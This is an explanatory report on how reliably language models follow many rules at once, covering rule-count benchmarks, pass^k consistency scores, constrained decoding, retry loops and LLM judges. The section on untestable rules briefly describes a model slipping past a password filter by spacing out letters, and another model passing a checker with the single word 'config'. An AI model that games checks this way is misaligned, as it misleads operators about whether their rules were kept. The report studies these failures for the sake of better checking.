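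A report that must contain 500 given words is an unusual request, and 68% is the share of rules kept, not the share of perfect reports. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026) measured how often responses kept every rule, using more realistic numbers of rules. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, all of which a program could check. Five rules were always the same: a word count range, a set first word, a set closing sentence, a number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest were words to include or avoid. The table shows the percentage of essays that kept every rule, out of 160 essays per model at each number of rules.

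| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Eliav says all five models had stopped producing perfect essays by 80 rules, which is nearly true, since only four of the 800 essays at that level were perfect.

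The decline is too steep to come from independent failures at a constant rate. With ten rules, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a perfect essay 93.8% of the time, which corresponds to following each rule 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of its essays would be perfect with 40 rules and 60% with 80, but the actual figures were 24% and zero. The average rule also got easier as the number grew, because the five fixed rules were harder than the others and made up a smaller share of the total. Sonnet must therefore have followed individual rules less reliably when there were more of them, as Harada and colleagues' models did.

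Eliav also varied the format and position of the rules. The format (bulleted list, plain text, prose or table) made little consistent difference, except that Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse with prose and tables at 40 and 80 rules. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

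Eliav advises operators with about 40 rules or more to redesign the prompt, for instance by splitting the rules across several steps, but has not yet tested whether splitting helps. Many real system prompts are easier than this test because some of their rules, such as "if the customer asks for a refund, give the order number", apply only to some outputs. If only ten of a prompt's 80 rules apply at a time, compliance may be closer to the first column of the table than to the fourth, although the model still has to identify those ten.

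Kutomanov measured how many rules a model could follow using the simplest possible rules, each of which replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 of them while making the right replacement 95% of the time. At that rate, if each of 37 rules applies once and failures are independent, the model makes all the replacements correctly only 15% of the time.

Models also follow instructions less reliably in long conversations. Kutomanov cites the SEQUOR benchmark, in which models had to keep to constraints for 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several. In another test, MMMT-IF, users added formatting requirements over as many as 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models satisfied by 22.3 percentage points, so much of the difficulty lay in finding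 requirements scattered through the conversation.

### Succeeding on every attempt

An average success rate does not show whether a model fails a few tasks every time or every task occasionally. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure that does. The benchmark tests language models as customer service agents for a shop and an airline. The agent receives written company policies and tools for looking up and changing records, and a second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents, the shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, including returns, exchanges and changes of address.

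The measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds c times in n attempts, then for that task

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. For example, suppose an agent succeeds on six of eight attempts. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and in 15 of them all four attempts are successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. The more common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Here pass@4 is 100%, because only two attempts failed and any group of four must include a success.

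GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 for the shop was below 25%. Not every failure was a broken policy, since agents in this setting can also misunderstand the customer or fail to finish a transaction, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out. Comparing databases also cannot detect a rule that an agent breaks only in what it tells the customer.

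Newer models do better, but recent pass^k scores are hard to find and compare. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, warns that organizations test models with different prompts, tool descriptions and numbers of attempts. LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench*, a leaderboard for a successor to the benchmark, lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro first in 2026 with 72.9%, but it covers only four models and the score is not pass^k.

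CAR-bench, another benchmark for agents, does publish both kinds of score. The table compares success on a single attempt with success on all three attempts (pass^3). The last column is the cube of the single-attempt score, which is what pass^3 would be if every task were equally hard for the model.

| Model | One attempt (%) | All of three (%) | All of three if tasks were equally hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
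| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 | 58 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68 | 53 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 65 | 54 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51 | 38 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47 | 31 | 10 |

All five models did far better on three attempts than predicted in the last column, so their failures were concentrated on particular tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.6 on one attempt but was less consistent. An operator can find tasks that always fail by testing each one once or twice. Tasks that fail one time in ten are more dangerous, because they often pass such a test.

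*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) applied the same idea to easy questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers every variant correctly on repeated attempts. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. The best model passed 92.4%. All five could answer every family's questions at least some of the time, so their failures came from inconsistency.

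Here too the errors must have clustered, because a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each attempt would get all 16 answers right (four attempts at each of four variants) only 61% of the time.

These results apply to rules only indirectly. Just 52 of the 544 questions test whether a model can follow strict instructions that go against its usual output, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that the most common mistakes involved position or direction (31%) and counting objects (23%). Kelly and colleagues also kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so ordinary easy questions would probably produce fewer failures.

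Dong and colleagues, whose study Kutomanov summarizes, rewrote tasks from IFEval in several similar ways and gave a model credit for a task only if it followed every version. Scores fell by up to 61.8% of their original value. GPT-5's score fell the least, by 18.3%.

### Models that propose and programs that check

If a model cannot keep every rule every time, other software can catch some of its failures. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and colleagues argued for this approach in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They argued that a language model spends the same amount of computation on each token however hard the problem is, so it cannot be working out a correct plan in general. In their view, it produces plausible guesses based on the text it was trained on. Asking it to check its own plan does not solve the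 problem, because checking a plan takes the same kind of reasoning as making one.

They recommended a loop instead, in which the model proposes a plan and separate programs test it against the rules of the task. If a program finds a fault, it adds a description of the fault to the prompt and the model tries again. Any plan that passes follows the rules the programs test, even if the model has no reliable grasp of those rules.

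The first part of this argument looks weaker than it did in 2024. A model that writes out its reasoning can spend more computation on a harder problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro applied the swapped programming symbols almost perfectly without any checker. But even if models can plan, the recommendation makes sense whenever a model sometimes breaks a rule and a program can detect the violation with little computation. The agents that wrote machine-checked proofs were very capable, and they still used a checker in this way.

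### Constrained decoding

A program can also enforce a rule while the model is writing. In constrained decoding, the model first calculates a probability for every possible next token, as usual. The program then works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output and sets the probability of all others to zero. To make the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again, it divides each by their sum:

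p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), where the sum runs over every permitted token u

The software picks a token from these new probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process starts again for the next one.

Suppose a model must answer a question with "Yes" or "No", but it gives "Maybe" a probability of 0.90, "Yes" 0.06 and "No" 0.04. A program then sets the probability of "Maybe" to zero. The other two add up to 0.10, so dividing each by 0.10 gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.40. The model now cannot break the rule, however probable "Maybe" was. This is the only method that completely removes the effect of the learned default on compliance. Developers often use it to guarantee formats such as JSON, where a program can always tell which characters may come next.

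In this example, the model's probabilities indicated that neither "Yes" nor "No" was a good answer, but a reader who sees only "Yes" can't know this. Likewise, blocking "Paris" in Rana's experiment would have prevented every violation, but the model would still have had no good one-word ending for "The capital of France is".

Constrained decoding also distorts answers in a less obvious way, because the program checks only whether a permitted output is still possible, not how good it would be. Suppose a model has to say what colour the sky is in exactly one word. It starts with "The" 90% of the time and "Blue" 10% of the time. Both are single words, so the program permits both. After "The", the model would normally stop only 1% of the time, but the rule forces it to stop. After "Blue", it would stop 90% of the time anyway. As a result, 90% of the answers under constrained decoding are "The".

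If the model instead wrote freely and the software kept only the one-word answers, "The" would make up 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of all answers written, and "Blue" would make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Ten out of every eleven answers kept would be "Blue".

### Checking and retrying

Discarding every answer that breaks a rule and asking again avoids this distortion, but it takes more attempts. If a model follows the rules with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average, or about ten in the sky example. With 80 independent rules, it needs about two attempts if it follows each rule 99% of the time, and about 60 if it follows each 95% of the time.

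Retrying is less effective when failures cluster in certain emails. In the example with hard and easy emails, 66% were perfect on the first attempt. If every email had that same chance, five attempts would produce a perfect version of 99.6% of them. But each attempt at a hard email succeeds only 4% of the time, so after five attempts 18% of the hard emails have a perfect version, and about 84% of all emails do.

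Rewriting a faulty draft can take less work than starting over, since most of it may already be fine. Elder and colleagues tested a version of this, which they call Instruction Boosting, on 538 requests with two to ten rules each. In the most effective practical variant, the model rewrote its answer five times, a language model judged how many rules each version followed, and the software kept the version with the highest score. With two rules, the largest gain was 7 percentage points, for a Mixtral model. With ten, it was 4 points, for Llama 3.3 70B, which went from following 66% of the rules to 70%. Rewriting worked better than writing five new answers.

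These improvements are small and require several times the computation. They are also improvements in the share of rules followed. The share of answers that follow all ten rules would be much lower than 70%.

Part of the problem was that the judge was right only 73% of the time. When the researchers used IFEval's checking programs to choose among the rewrites instead, the gain with ten rules more than doubled, to 8.5 points. Llama still followed only 75% of the rules, because even a perfect checker can't choose a good rewrite if the model hasn't written one.

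### Rules that a program cannot test

A program can count words, look for a required sentence or check that an order number exists. Rules such as "be polite", "don't give legal advice" or "don't weaken the terms we agreed" are much harder for a program to check. Even a ban on revealing a password is only partly testable. A filter can block the exact password, but the model might put spaces between the letters or give an equally useful hint.

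A checker also tests only what its author thought of. Yoon and colleagues' model satisfied the checker with the single word "config", and a system that retries until the checker accepts an answer could select similar responses. Elder and colleagues looked for this and found that boosting made at most seven of the 538 answers drift off topic.

For rules about meaning, operators often use another language model as the judge. Its mistakes can be costly in both directions. Suppose, as with Llama at ten rules, that a model follows 66% of its rules, and that a judge is right 73% of the time whether or not the model followed the rule. The share of the judge's complaints that are justified is then

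(0.34 × 0.73) / (0.34 × 0.73 + 0.66 × 0.27) ≈ 0.58

so about four in ten complaints would be about rules that the model had followed. The judge would also miss 27% of the real violations.

Judges can also be lenient. Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers written under ten rules, and it accepted 65.7% of them as following every rule. When a program checked the answers, only 21.3% did. With five rules, the figures were 81.5% for GPT-4o and 57.4% for the program. A judge has to check all ten rules, so it may miss some of them, just as the model that wrote the answers did.

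Using the same model as writer and judge makes this worse, because a model that misunderstood a rule while writing will probably misunderstand it again while checking. A judge from another company helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge how well 13 models followed company instructions on 600 customer and support questions. It counted the fewest violations for GPT-5 (660) and the most for Gemini 2.0 Flash (1,330). Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the 13 models, and its own count placed it third, with 731 violations. The researchers chose it as the judge because it had agreed best with human evaluators on a sample of the answers, but its count would miss any violation it did not recognize in its own writing.
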